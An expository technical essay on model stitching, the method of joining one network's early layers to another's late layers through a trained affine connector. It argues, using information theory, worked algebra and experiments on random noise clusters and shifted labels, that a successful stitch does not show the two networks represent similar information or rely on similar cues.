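# Why model stitching can succeed between functionally different representations

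## What model stitching is and what a successful stitch is taken to show

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining parts of them. A researcher cuts each network at some depth, connects the early part of one to the late part of the other through a small trainable map, and measures how well the hybrid does the task. When the hybrid performs about as well as the network that supplied the late part, researchers often conclude that the two networks represent their inputs similarly. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014).

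A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activations. The last layer's output is the network's answer, such as a probability for each category an image might belong to. A layer's representation is the function that maps the network's input to that layer's activations. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the answers more accurate, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights, and the twelfth neuron of a layer in one network need not correspond to the twelfth neuron in the other. Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether such differences are real or only apparent. When they fed the output of one classifier's early layers straight into the late layers of another, with no map in between, the hybrid mislabelled more than 99% of images. This result doesn't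 answer the question, because the hybrid would fail just as badly if the two networks had the same neurons in a different order.

Model stitching uses a trainable map to test whether one network can use another's representations. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) ask, "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suggest that knowing whether two models encode similar information could support soft guarantees that an AI system is safe, fair or robust.

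### The stitched network

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, A, and the network that supplies the late layers the receiver, B. Other papers speak of source and target, or of bottom and top models, and some swap the letters. Write A_early for the sender's layers up to the cut, B_early and B_late for the receiver's layers before and after its own cut, and s for the connector, the small map between the networks. The intact receiver is B = B_late ∘ B_early, where the sign ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The stitched network is

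F = B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early

The sender's early layers turn an image x into activations A_early(x). The connector maps these to s(A_early(x)), which has the size that the receiver's next layer accepts, and the receiver's late layers turn the result into an answer. Both networks stay frozen, so training changes only the connector's weights.

The order matters. Stitching A into B and stitching B into A are separate experiments, and they can come out differently.

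Almost everyone uses an affine connector, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Between convolutional layers, the connector is usually much more restricted. A convolutional layer arranges its activations on a grid that follows the layout of the image, with a fixed number of values, called channels, at each position. If two such layers each have 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 65,536 values per image, an unrestricted matrix between them would have about 4.3 billion entries. The usual connector, a 1×1 convolution, applies the same 64 × 64 matrix and 64 offsets at every position, so it has only 4,096 weights plus the offsets. It can mix channels but cannot move information from one position to another.

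In a transformer, the counterpart of the 1×1 convolution is a token-wise linear map. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. The connector multiplies each token separately by the same matrix. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used a 768 × 768 matrix. In their convolutional networks, they put batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, before and after the 1×1 convolution. They say this helps optimisation without making the connector more expressive. They also tried convolutions that take in neighbouring positions, up to 9 × 9, and found that the size hardly affected the stitched network's error.

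When the two grids differ in size, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, resize by interpolating between grid points before applying the connector. Hernandez and colleagues use strided convolutions to shrink a grid and copy values to enlarge it.

### What the connector learns to do

Researchers have trained connectors towards three different targets, and a good deal hangs on the choice.

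Researchers most often train the connector, s, using the true labels as targets. They run labelled images through the stitched network, compare its predictions with the labels, and adjust s to reduce the error. The error signal passes backwards through the receiver's frozen late layers to s, so s learns to produce activations that make those particular layers give the right answer.

Csiszárik and colleagues mostly trained the connector to match the receiver's soft outputs instead. If the intact receiver assigns an image 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% fox, the stitched network should produce the same probabilities. The connector is therefore trained to make the stitched network imitate the receiver rather than solve the task. They also tried training with true labels, which gave highly correlated results and did not change their main observations.

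Both of these count as task-loss stitching because they evaluate the connector by the stitched network's output and include no term for the activations at the join.

Direct matching fits the connector to bring s(A_early(x)) as close as possible to B_early(x), the activations that the receiver itself produces for the same image. The fit uses neither labels nor the receiver's late layers, which are needed only when the researcher tests the finished hybrid. For an affine connector, the fit is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so gradient descent is unnecessary. The solution is also a good starting point for task-loss training. Csiszárik and colleagues report that connectors started from random weights sometimes got stuck at poor solutions, whereas those started from the least-squares fit did consistently well.

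### The stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues define the score as a difference of errors. Over all connectors in the permitted family, take the lowest error that the stitched network can reach, and subtract the error of the intact receiver:

stitching penalty = error(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − error(B)

A positive penalty means that the swap made the receiver worse, zero means that it made no difference to its performance, and a negative penalty means that the hybrid outperforms the original. Bansal and colleagues get the sign wrong right after defining the penalty. They write that a "non-negative" penalty shows the sender's representation to be at least as good as the receiver's early layers, but by their own definition the penalty must be zero or less. The error remains in the conference proceedings version. Their appendix uses the sign correctly, describing a case where stitching improved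 a network as a negative penalty.

In Lenc and Vedaldi's early results, the receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error of 0.43 on the ImageNet validation images, and the sender was another network trained on the same ImageNet data. With the cut at the third convolutional layer, the stitched network had an error of 0.46, so the penalty was 0.46 − 0.43 = 0.03, or three percentage points. The penalty was zero at the first convolutional layer and 0.07 at the fifth. Some papers instead report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. For the cut at the third layer, this is 0.54 / 0.57, or about 95%.

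Papers differ on whether a penalty of 0.03 counts as success. Lenc and Vedaldi called this result, from a stitch at the third layer, a very good level of equivalence. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) counts two networks as compatible only if the stitched network's test accuracy is at least as high as the receiver's, and by that rule the stitch fails. Much of the literature uses "low penalty" in Lenc and Vedaldi's looser sense.

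The penalty is defined using the best possible connector, but training finds only a good one. Apart from sampling noise, any error in the measured penalty therefore makes it too high. Csiszárik and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Because a failed stitch may mean only that training didn't find a good enough connector, the arguments over stitching focus on successful stitches.

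### The results of 2021

Two groups independently revived the technique in 2021 and reached similar findings. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks in each pair differed only in their random initialisation. The pairs covered several residual networks of different width and depth, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Bansal and colleagues stitched one network of each pair into the other at successive depths. The hybrid's error stayed close to that of the originals at every depth, and they summarised the gap as no more than 3%. Pairs trained on separate halves of the data behaved the same way. They named the property stitching connectivity and conjectured that it holds for almost any two networks trained with the same standard procedure on natural data.

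Bansal and colleagues then stitched three self-supervised networks, trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, into a network trained with labels. Self-supervised training builds a representation from unlabelled images and adds only a simple classifier at the end, so the labels don't influence the layers below it. The gap after stitching was at most 5%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity index that compares two sets of activations directly, gave such pairs scores from 0.35 to 0.9, and Bansal and colleagues argued that stitching measured similarity more accurately.

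They also tested whether stitching could improve the receiver. When they stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000, the receiver performed better. Wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the other way round.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of networks that differed in their random initialization, using three convolutional architectures. Task-loss stitching reached nearly the receiver's full accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, a small residual network. Its lowest result in any of the architectures was 80% of the receiver's accuracy, when the stitch came right after ResNet-20's first convolution. Direct matching did clearly worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, stitched Inception networks scored between 99.8% and 100.1% of the receiver's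 accuracy. The CelebA figures somewhat overstate the method's success because, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gives the more common answer for each attribute already reaches about 88% of the receiver's accuracy.

Both groups took their results as evidence about representations. Csiszárik and colleagues called "matchability" a robust property of common vision models and treated the stitched pairs as known cases of functional similarity, worth studying to learn how they are similar. Bansal and colleagues made a stronger claim. They contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has different internals, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with similar internals. They argued that their stitching results favour the Anna Karenina scenario and that networks from separate training runs have essentially equivalent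 internal representations. They added that stitching connectivity is not trivial, since two networks with the same architecture but very different representations would not have it.

The interpretation depends on that last claim. The experiments show that certain hybrids work, but to conclude anything from this about what the networks represent, one has to assume that hybrids of unlike networks would not work.

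### From a working hybrid to similar information

Smith and colleagues describe it as a common belief in the field that two representations which can stand in for each other must capture similar information. Lenc and Vedaldi framed their original question as whether two representations capture the same visual information. Hernandez and colleagues reason that if two representations can serve similar purposes, then in some sense they encode similar information. Few papers set the reasoning out in full, but it comes to something like this:

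1. The stitched network matches the receiver's accuracy.
2. The connector is too weak to do the work itself.
3. The receiver's late layers work well only on activations like their own.

So the connector has turned the sender's representation into the relevant part of the receiver's, and the two encode similar information.

Each premise supports a different step of the inference. If the hybrid is accurate, the receiver's late layers must have received something they could use. If they can use only activations like the receiver's own, the connector must have supplied such activations. If the connector can do little more than mix channels, whatever made its output resemble the receiver's activations must already have been present in the sender, in other coordinates. Bansal and colleagues come close to stating the intermediate conclusion for the simple case of a fully connected network with a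 linear connector. They write that stitching in this case shows whether a linear map can turn one representation into the other within the subspace that matters for low loss.

Equal accuracy is the easiest of the premises to check, but it can hold for reasons that make it mostly uninformative. If the intact receiver scores badly on the test images, perhaps because they differ from its training images, then a stitched model can easily match it. The same is true on a task where always giving the same answer scores well. Equal accuracy can also hide disagreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can be wrong on entirely different images, and so disagree on 20% of the test set.

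Bansal and colleagues defend the use of a weak connector under the heading "stitching is not learning". They were concerned that a sufficiently powerful connector could turn any representation into any other, so they stitched an untrained network into a trained one as a check. Hernandez and colleagues used random networks as a control for the same reason. Low penalties for senders that had learned nothing, or for made-up activations that never came from a network, would count against the premise. Bansal and colleagues take penalties below zero as a sign that the sender's representation is better than the receiver's, but the connector was also trained on the task, and part of the gain could come from that training. Stitching a network to itself at the same layer would give a rough idea of how large that part is, since the sender then contributes nothing new.

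The premise about the receiver's late layers has the least explicit defence, and training on task loss does not support it, because nothing in that loss rewards activations that resemble the receiver's own. Hernandez and colleagues raised the possibility that a connector might find unrealistic activations that still produce the right answers, and called this the hacking hypothesis. Balogh and Jelasity proposed a similar explanation, in which the connector produces out-of-distribution representations, meaning activations that the receiver's layer would not produce on normal inputs. One can test the premise by measuring how far s(A_early(x)) lies from B_early(x) on the same images, or by training a detector on the receiver's normal activations and checking whether it flags the connector's output as foreign. Another test is to stitch together layers that plainly do different jobs, such as an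 early and a late layer of one network. If that works as well as stitching matching layers, the receiver can use a wider range of inputs than the argument assumes.

Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion, because the premises concern only the part of the representation that the receiver's late layers use to get the answer right. For a ten-class task, that part might encode little more than the class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* describes a successful stitch more cautiously as forward compatibility, meaning that the representations of two models can be aligned to solve a given task. The claim that the models also encode similar information is stronger, and how much stronger depends on what "information" means.

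## Same information, same usable information and same use

When researchers say that two networks represent their inputs similarly, they can mean quite different things. Smith and colleagues give the example of two networks that recognise birds, one by their song and the other by their appearance. They add a second pair in which both networks look at the bird, but one goes by its shape and the other by its plumage. They count the networks in each pair as different. Someone else might call them similar, because they tell the same species apart. The word "similar" can stand for at least four claims:

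- Same information: the two representations carry the same information about the input.
- Same usable information: a reader of limited ability, such as a linear map, can extract the same information from both.
- Same cue: the two networks rely on the same input pattern for their decisions.
- Same role: later layers do the same thing with both representations.

A pair of networks can satisfy one of these and fail another, so evidence for one claim need not support the rest.

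### What an accurate hybrid entails

Information theory measures information in bits. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone has seen the image. For ten equally common classes this is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information I(Z; Y) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use these quantities to define "same information" exactly. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X carry the same information if

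I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

This means that someone who knows either representation learns nothing more about the input from the other. Almudévar and Ortega also define a weaker relation that replaces the input X with the label Y. Representations that satisfy only the weaker relation contain the same information about the label but may differ in any other information they retain.

A successful stitch is evidence only about the label information in the sender's representation, Z. The stitched network computes its prediction Ŷ from Z. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on Z can increase its mutual information with the label Y, so I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y). Any label information in the prediction must therefore already be in Z. The connector is trained on labelled images, but its weights are fixed at test time, so they contain no information about the label of any particular test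 image.

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into bits. If a network picks the wrong one of K classes with probability e, the remaining uncertainty about the label is

H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the other term covers the uncertainty about which class is correct when the prediction is wrong. With 99% accuracy on ten balanced classes, h(0.01) is about 0.081 and 0.01 × log₂ 9 is about 0.032, so at most about 0.11 bits of uncertainty remain. The sender's representation must therefore contain at least about 3.21 of the 3.32 bits of label information. At 90% accuracy, this minimum falls to about 2.54 bits.

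This bound rules out a sender that has lost the class, since it could not support an accurate hybrid. But a "sender" that passed the pixels through unchanged would also meet the bound, because every representation is a function of the image and so carries no more information about the label than the image does. Meeting the bound is therefore not evidence of similarity.

The representations of two accurate networks are nearly equivalent under Almudévar and Ortega's weaker relation even before anyone trains a connector between them. If the intact sender and the intact receiver each classify 99% of images correctly, each representation leaves at most 0.11 bits of uncertainty about the label, so neither can add more than 0.11 bits about the label to what the other provides. The representations could still differ in almost all the other information they carry about the image, since a 32 × 32 colour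 photograph takes 24,576 bits to store uncompressed and its ten-class label takes only 3.32.

Lenc and Vedaldi noticed a version of this problem when they introduced model stitching. They call two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other for every image. Such a map always exists when the first representation is invertible, because the map can recover the image from the first representation and then apply the second. They concluded that the map's structure matters as well as its existence, and for their purposes a useful map had to be simple.

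### What a limited reader can extract

Requiring a simple map changes the question from what a representation contains to what a particular reader can get out of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. With unlimited computation, one can work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, but any reader with realistic computing power predicts far better from the plain text.

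Their measure, V-information, makes the reader explicit. V is a set of predictors, called the predictive family, that stands for everything the reader is able to do. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it receives Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it gives a limited reader more usable information.

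Suppose the input is two fair coin flips, a and b, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. One network represents the input as (a, b) and another as (a, c), where c equals the label. Either pair determines the other, so both carry the same two bits about the input. Let the reader be a linear classifier that outputs a probability. It can read the label directly from c, so (a, c) gives it one bit of usable information about the label. With (a, b), it can do no better than assign 50% to each answer every time, so it gets no usable information.

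Two layers of a real network can also carry the same information but differ in how much of it a linear classifier can use. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier that discards nothing about the image until its final stage. Each block adds a function of one half of the activations to the other half, so subtracting the same function undoes the step. One version matched the 24.7% ImageNet error of a standard residual network, but it used 181 million parameters where the standard network used 26 million. A fully invertible version with 29 million parameters had an error of 26.7%. All the layers before the final stage carry the same Shannon information about the image, yet the classes become easier to separate linearly with depth.

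In stitching, the reader is the connector followed by the receiver's frozen late layers. Almudévar and Ortega build a predictive family from exactly these parts: the late layers on their own, which read the receiver's representation Z_B, and the late layers behind any permitted connector, which read the sender's representation Z_A. The usable information about the label that Z_B provides beyond Z_A is then

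I_V(Z_B → Y | Z_A) = max(0, inf_s CE(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − CE(B))

where CE is the average log loss on the true labels and inf_s is its lowest value over the permitted connectors. This is the stitching penalty, with log loss in place of the error rate and with negative values set to zero. A result of zero means that, for this reader, the receiver's own early layers offer nothing about the label that the sender's lack. That is a one-way relation, so Almudévar and Ortega require a good stitch in each direction before they call two representations functionally similar.

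This reader can be powerful. Researchers keep the connector weak, but the late layers behind it can make up most of a deep network. Bansal and colleagues present this as an advantage over linear probes because it lets them study early layers with "powerful nonlinear decoders". But the late layers can't adapt, so a stitch tests whether an affine map can move the sender's activations to places where these particular layers give the right answers.

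The result also depends on which answers count as right. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that group into 20 broader ones. They stitched the same frozen early layers for both tasks and divided the hybrid's accuracy by the receiver's. With rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in training, the ratio was at least as high for the 20 broad classes as for the 100 narrow ones. Both comparisons used identical representations, so a higher ratio meant only that the task required less of them, not that the representations were more similar.

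They also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. When fitted maps could reproduce each representation almost exactly from the other, stitching nearly always worked. But stitched networks often kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy even when the best fitted map recovered little of the variation in the activations. All 58 networks learned from labels, and the comparisons stayed within one type of architecture, so the result may not carry over to transformers or language models.

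### Cue and role

The same reader can get the same information about the label from two networks that rely on different cues. Suppose both bird networks receive video clips with sound, in which song and plumage each identify the species perfectly. A linear map could then recover the species equally well from the network that uses song and the one that uses plumage. On ordinary clips, a score based on the label alone can't distinguish the networks. They would disagree only on clips where the cues conflict, such as footage of a robin with a blackbird's song dubbed over it.

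A cue is what a whole network bases its decision on, whereas information can be present in a representation without affecting that decision. An early layer of the plumage network may well carry information about the song that the later layers ignore. Networks with different cues can therefore have early layers with the same information. Smith and colleagues conflate cues with information in their definition, which treats a difference in the patterns a network uses as a difference in the information it captures. They are more careful in some of their tests with coloured digits, where they remove the receiver's cue from the images altogether.

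To isolate role, they also trained a classifier on greyscale MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stitched it to itself, but trained the connector on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. Sender and receiver were the same network cut at the same layer, so their representations had the same information, the same usable information and the same cue. The connector had to move the activations for a 7 to where the late layers would classify them as an 8. It succeeded, especially when the cut was at a later layer, where the hybrid was about as accurate on the shifted labels as the intact network was on the correct ones. The digit's new role came from the labels used to train the connector, since nothing in the sender's representation of a 7 marked it for use as an 8.

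### Competing definitions of functional similarity

Much of the literature calls what stitching measures "functional similarity", but authors define the term in different ways. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reserves it for comparisons of the networks' outputs and uses "representational similarity" for comparisons of their intermediate activations.

Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues focus on whether one network's representation can stand in for another's. Bansal and colleagues accept that the result then depends on the task, as a trade-off for ignoring features irrelevant to that task. *KLAS* (2026), which uses similarity to choose how to stitch networks for a better balance of accuracy and efficiency, defines functional similarity as preserving the receiver's original output behaviour. On its account, high functional similarity implies that the sender's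 representation contains enough task-relevant information for the receiver, even if the two networks' representations differ in geometry. The data-processing inequality supports this limited inference.

Hernandez and colleagues call two representations functionally similar if the models use them for the same or similar purposes. This is closer to having the same role, and a swap tests it only indirectly, because a connector can give a representation a purpose it did not have before, as the shifted digits show. They also infer that the representations contain similar information, but the shared information may be very limited. As they mention, networks might discard information layer by layer until only the class remains, and the connector would then only need to pass on the class.

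*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that a meaningful notion of functional similarity should reflect how far two models rely on similar cues, meaning patterns in the input. The paper therefore adds a test of shared invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a representation the same. Smith and colleagues share the concern about cues but do not redefine the term. They accept that stitching detects functional compatibility but deny that compatibility shows similarity. *Grounding Functional Similarity* concedes that there is no "oracle" notion of functional similarity to check any of these definitions against.

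Part of the dispute is therefore about what "functional similarity" means, and the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether stitching is a valid test of it. Suppose someone stitches the bird network that uses shape into the one that uses plumage, and the hybrid is as accurate as the receiver. The result is correct if functional similarity means interchangeability, but a false positive if it means reliance on the same cue.

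Interchangeability needs a more exact definition before we can use it to settle cases. The hybrid with shifted labels gives a different answer from the intact receiver on nearly every image, so it fails if the swap must preserve the receiver's outputs. It succeeds easily by Bansal and colleagues' penalty, because the intact receiver gets almost every shifted label wrong. Smith and colleagues count it as a success by a stricter test, which compares the hybrid's accuracy with the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

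Agreeing on terms would not settle other parts of the dispute. Bansal and colleagues illustrate their Anna Karenina scenario with curve detectors that all vision models would share. A curve detector responds to a specific pattern in the image, so the scenario is a claim about what the networks detect in their input. Interchangeability on a labelling task doesn't establish that claim. Lenc and Vedaldi's original question also concerned visual information well beyond the label.

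The stronger claims matter most for predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Interchangeability is enough for an engineer who only wants a working hybrid. But applying a finding about one network's safety or fairness to another requires knowing which cues each network relies on, because a cue that identifies the right answer in the test images may not do so on other inputs.

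## How a linear connector can join a well-separated representation to an unrelated receiver

Researchers keep the connector affine so that it can't do the classification itself. An affine map can't separate two classes that the sender leaves mixed together. But if the sender gathers each class into a tight cluster, the connector only has to move each cluster to where the receiver's late layers classify it correctly. An affine map can often do that even when the sender's clusters are unrelated to anything the receiver learned.

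### Sending each class mean to a target

Suppose the task has K classes, and let μ_k be the sender's average activation on class k. For each class, let the target t_k be an activation at the cut that the receiver's late layers assign to class k. The receiver's own activation on any class-k image it classifies correctly can serve as the target.

The connector has the form s(z) = Wz + b, and we want s(μ_k) = t_k for every class. Subtracting the equation for class 1 from the others removes b:

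W(μ_k − μ_1) = t_k − t_1, for k = 2, …, K

If the K − 1 differences on the left are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix W solves all these equations at once, whatever the targets are. Setting b = t_1 − Wμ_1 then maps μ_1 to t_1. Means with this property are called affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line, and four if they don't lie in one plane. K affinely independent points need at least K − 1 dimensions, so ten classes need nine and 1,000 classes need 999. Points drawn at random from a space with enough dimensions are affinely independent with probability one.

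Individual images scatter around their class mean. If an image of class k has the activation μ_k + n, the connector sends it to t_k + Wn. The length of Wn is at most σ_max(W) times the length of n, where σ_max(W), the largest singular value of W, is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Suppose the receiver assigns class k to every point within a distance ρ of t_k. The stitched network then classifies the image correctly whenever

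‖n‖ < ρ / σ_max(W)

How well W works depends on how tight the sender's clusters are compared with the distances between their means, and on how those means are arranged. The absolute size of the activations doesn't matter, because if they were all ten times larger, a W ten times smaller would give the same result. If three means lie almost on a line and their targets form a wide triangle, W has to stretch one direction a great deal, and it stretches the noise in that direction by the same factor.

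### A worked example with three classes

Let the sender's class means be e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1), and let the receiver's targets be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). The matrix with the targets as its columns does the job, with b = 0:

W = [ 2 0 −2 ; 0 2 −2 ]

Multiplying W by e₁ gives the first column of W, (2, 0), and multiplying it by e₂ and e₃ gives the second and third columns. The singular values of W are √12 (about 3.46) and 2.

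Suppose the receiver assigns each point to the class of the nearest target. The two closest targets, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart, so a point must move at least 1.41 from its target before its class can change. Noise in the sender shorter than 1.41 / 3.46 ≈ 0.41 therefore cannot change the class.

This limit is conservative because W stretches vectors by 3.46 only when it sends them along the diagonal (1, 1). The nearest class boundary lies in the perpendicular direction, where the factor is 2. Calculating the distance to each boundary separately raises the limit to about 0.67. Noise that shifts all three sender coordinates by the same amount has no effect, because the columns of W sum to zero.

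Reordering the columns of W relabels the classes. With the columns (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, 0), the receiver assigns the first cluster to class 2, the second to class 3 and the third to class 1. The singular values stay the same, so the limit of 0.41 does too. The connector can assign the clusters to the wrong classes exactly as easily as to the right ones here, because the three means are equally far apart. With unevenly spaced means, every relabelling is still possible as long as the means are affinely independent, but some work only at lower noise levels than others.

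### What changes for a 1×1 convolution

The derivation assumes that W can combine any part of the sender's activation with any other. A 1×1 convolution can't, because it applies one matrix to the channels at each position separately. To map a class mean exactly to its target, that same matrix would have to map the mean's channel values at every position to the target's values at the same position. Ten classes on a 7 × 7 grid give 490 vectors to map, but an affine map on 64 channels can send at most 65 affinely independent vectors to freely chosen points.

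A 1×1 convolution therefore can't generally reproduce a pattern chosen in advance. It may still produce another pattern that the receiver assigns to the intended class, since the receiver's late layers combine positions themselves. The algebra no longer guarantees this, so one has to train the connector to find out.

The restriction disappears at one cut, just before a residual network's final linear classifier. By that point the network has averaged each channel over all positions, leaving a single position, so a 1×1 convolution there is an ordinary unrestricted matrix. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, has 2,048 channels at this cut, more than enough for the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to be affinely independent.

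### Random clusters in place of a sender

Smith and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the clusters represent nothing. They generated artificial activations instead of using a sender network. For each class, they drew a random array of the shape that the receiver expects at the cut, with entries between 0 and 1, as the cluster's centre. They then made 6,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples per class by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of the centre and clipping the results to between 0 and 1. They trained only the connector.

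Ten such clusters were fully compatible with a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, that had learned to read digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. Smith and colleagues then generated 1,000 clusters and stitched them into an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that classifies 76.13% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The hybrid's accuracy on the noise was 4.77% and 4.11% at the first two cuts, 96.59% at the third and 100% at the next three. These results came from a single untuned run of 20 epochs (passes through the training data). With a second set of pretrained weights, which scores 80.86% on ImageNet, the stitch reached 99.8% at the third cut after three epochs and 100% at the later cuts they tried.

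The hybrid scored 100% on samples from tight artificial clusters, which are much easier to classify than photographs, so the score doesn't show that noise represents ImageNet better than the network's own representation does. Each class label had its own cluster, but the clusters carried no information about any image. The receiver's late layers still sorted the samples into 1,000 classes, even though they had learned from photographs.

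Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left the usual setting, in which the connector learns from the task that the receiver was trained on. They did so to make sure that no information about the receiver's images could leak through the sender. A defender of stitching could object that nobody compares networks by stitching labelled noise, and this does limit what the experiment shows about ordinary comparisons. But the experiment still shows that a working hybrid doesn't imply similar information, because the hybrid works here without it.

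The mechanism doesn't by itself explain the failures at the first two cuts. The clusters there had the same noise level as at the last three cuts, where accuracy was 100%, and at least as many entries to tell them apart, so overlap between clusters can't be the reason. The failures may come from the connector's restriction. At the first cut, ResNet-50 has 64 channels and 3,136 positions, and the connector must use the same small matrix at every position. Smith and colleagues suggest that slightly longer training might have been enough. We can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

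### Looser clusters and fewer clusters

If stitching works because the clusters are tight, it should work less well when they are looser. Smith and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-18 receivers, one trained on MNIST digits and one on plain patches of colour. They cut each network before its third block, kept the cluster centres fixed and increased the noise. The noise level, which they call a radius, is the standard deviation of each entry.

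| Receiver | Intact, on its own task | Stitched, noise 0.5 | Stitched, noise 0.9 | Stitched, noise 0.99 | Stitched, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Colour patches | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

Accuracy falls as the noise grows, as the mechanism predicts. A stitch counts as successful if it at least matches the receiver's own accuracy. By this rule, the MNIST stitch succeeds at a noise level of 0.5 and fails at 0.9 and above. The colour stitch narrowly fails at every noise level in the table because its receiver is 100% accurate.

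Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to clusters that are harder to separate, but a rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. At this cut, a ResNet-18 that takes MNIST-sized images has 128 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, or 2,048 entries. Two random centres of that size are about 18.5 apart, so the midpoint is about 9.2 from each. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 in every entry also has a standard deviation of 1.0 along the line between the centres. A sample would therefore have to stray by nine standard deviations, or about eight after clipping, to end up closer to the wrong centre. A classifier that knew the centres would make almost no errors even at the highest noise level in the table.

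The clusters are therefore still separable, but a 1×1 convolution followed by frozen layers can't use all of that separation. If only each channel's average over the 16 positions got through, the margin would shrink to about two standard deviations, and errors would be common. The measured 96% lies between these two extremes. The late layers plausibly recovered some of the differences between positions and lost the rest, although Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

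The calculation also shows that typical behaviour can be far from the worst-case limit in the derivation. Noise of this size has a length of about 45 before clipping, several times the distance to the midpoint. But it rarely changes the class, because it is spread over 2,048 directions and very little of it points towards another centre.

Fewer clusters make the task easier because the connector has fewer means to place. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched ten, five and two random clusters into the ImageNet network and into a version trained on stylised images. With two clusters, the ImageNet stitch reached 100% within one epoch.

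Results with VGG19, which lacks the skip connections of a residual network, are harder to explain. Noise clusters stitched well into VGG19 networks trained to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and into those trained on digits whose background colour matched the label. With receivers trained to recognise the colour, accuracy varied widely between cuts and between training runs. Smith and colleagues took the network with the worst result at the earliest cut and retrained its connector from several random starting points, and accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. New noise clusters gave similar results, and other learning rates didn't help.

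Since the same kind of noise worked with other VGG19 receivers, the difficulty must come from these receivers or from training the connector. Smith and colleagues propose that skip connections may make stitching easier. They also point out that each channel at that cut has 1,024 positions in VGG19 and 49 in ResNet-18, so the same matrix has to work for about 21 times as many positions in VGG19. They did not test either idea.

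### Stitching a network to itself with shifted labels

Reordering the columns of W in the worked example corresponds to the self-stitching experiment in which a digit classifier ended up labeling every 7 as an 8. The connector could have left the activations unchanged with the ordinary labels, but the shifted labels required it to map each digit's cluster to the next digit's target.

Smith and colleagues ran this experiment with ResNet-18 networks on greyscale MNIST, colour patches without digits, and digits on a background whose colour matched the label. The intact networks scored 99% on the first and 100% on the other two. They trained three networks on each kind of data and shifted the labels by one, two and three places. At the later cuts, the hybrids matched the intact networks. At the early cuts, the greyscale hybrids always lost some accuracy, while the colour-patch hybrids could still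 score 100% even when cut before the first residual block. For one MNIST network, they tried every possible shift and got similar curves for all nine that changed the labels. The connector could evidently learn any of these wrong labellings about equally well, as one would expect if it simply moves clusters.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the losses at early cuts occur because some classes form much better clusters than others in early layers, but they didn't investigate further. Another possible explanation is that the connector acts on each position separately. Early layers still follow the layout of the image, so such a connector can't turn the strokes of a 7 into the strokes of an 8. It can turn red into green, because a plain patch has the same colour everywhere, which would explain why the colour networks did better at the earliest cut. Both explanations fit the published results,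 and both could be true. Training an unrestricted affine connector at the same early cuts would help to distinguish them, since it could move strokes but would still be affected by poor clusters.

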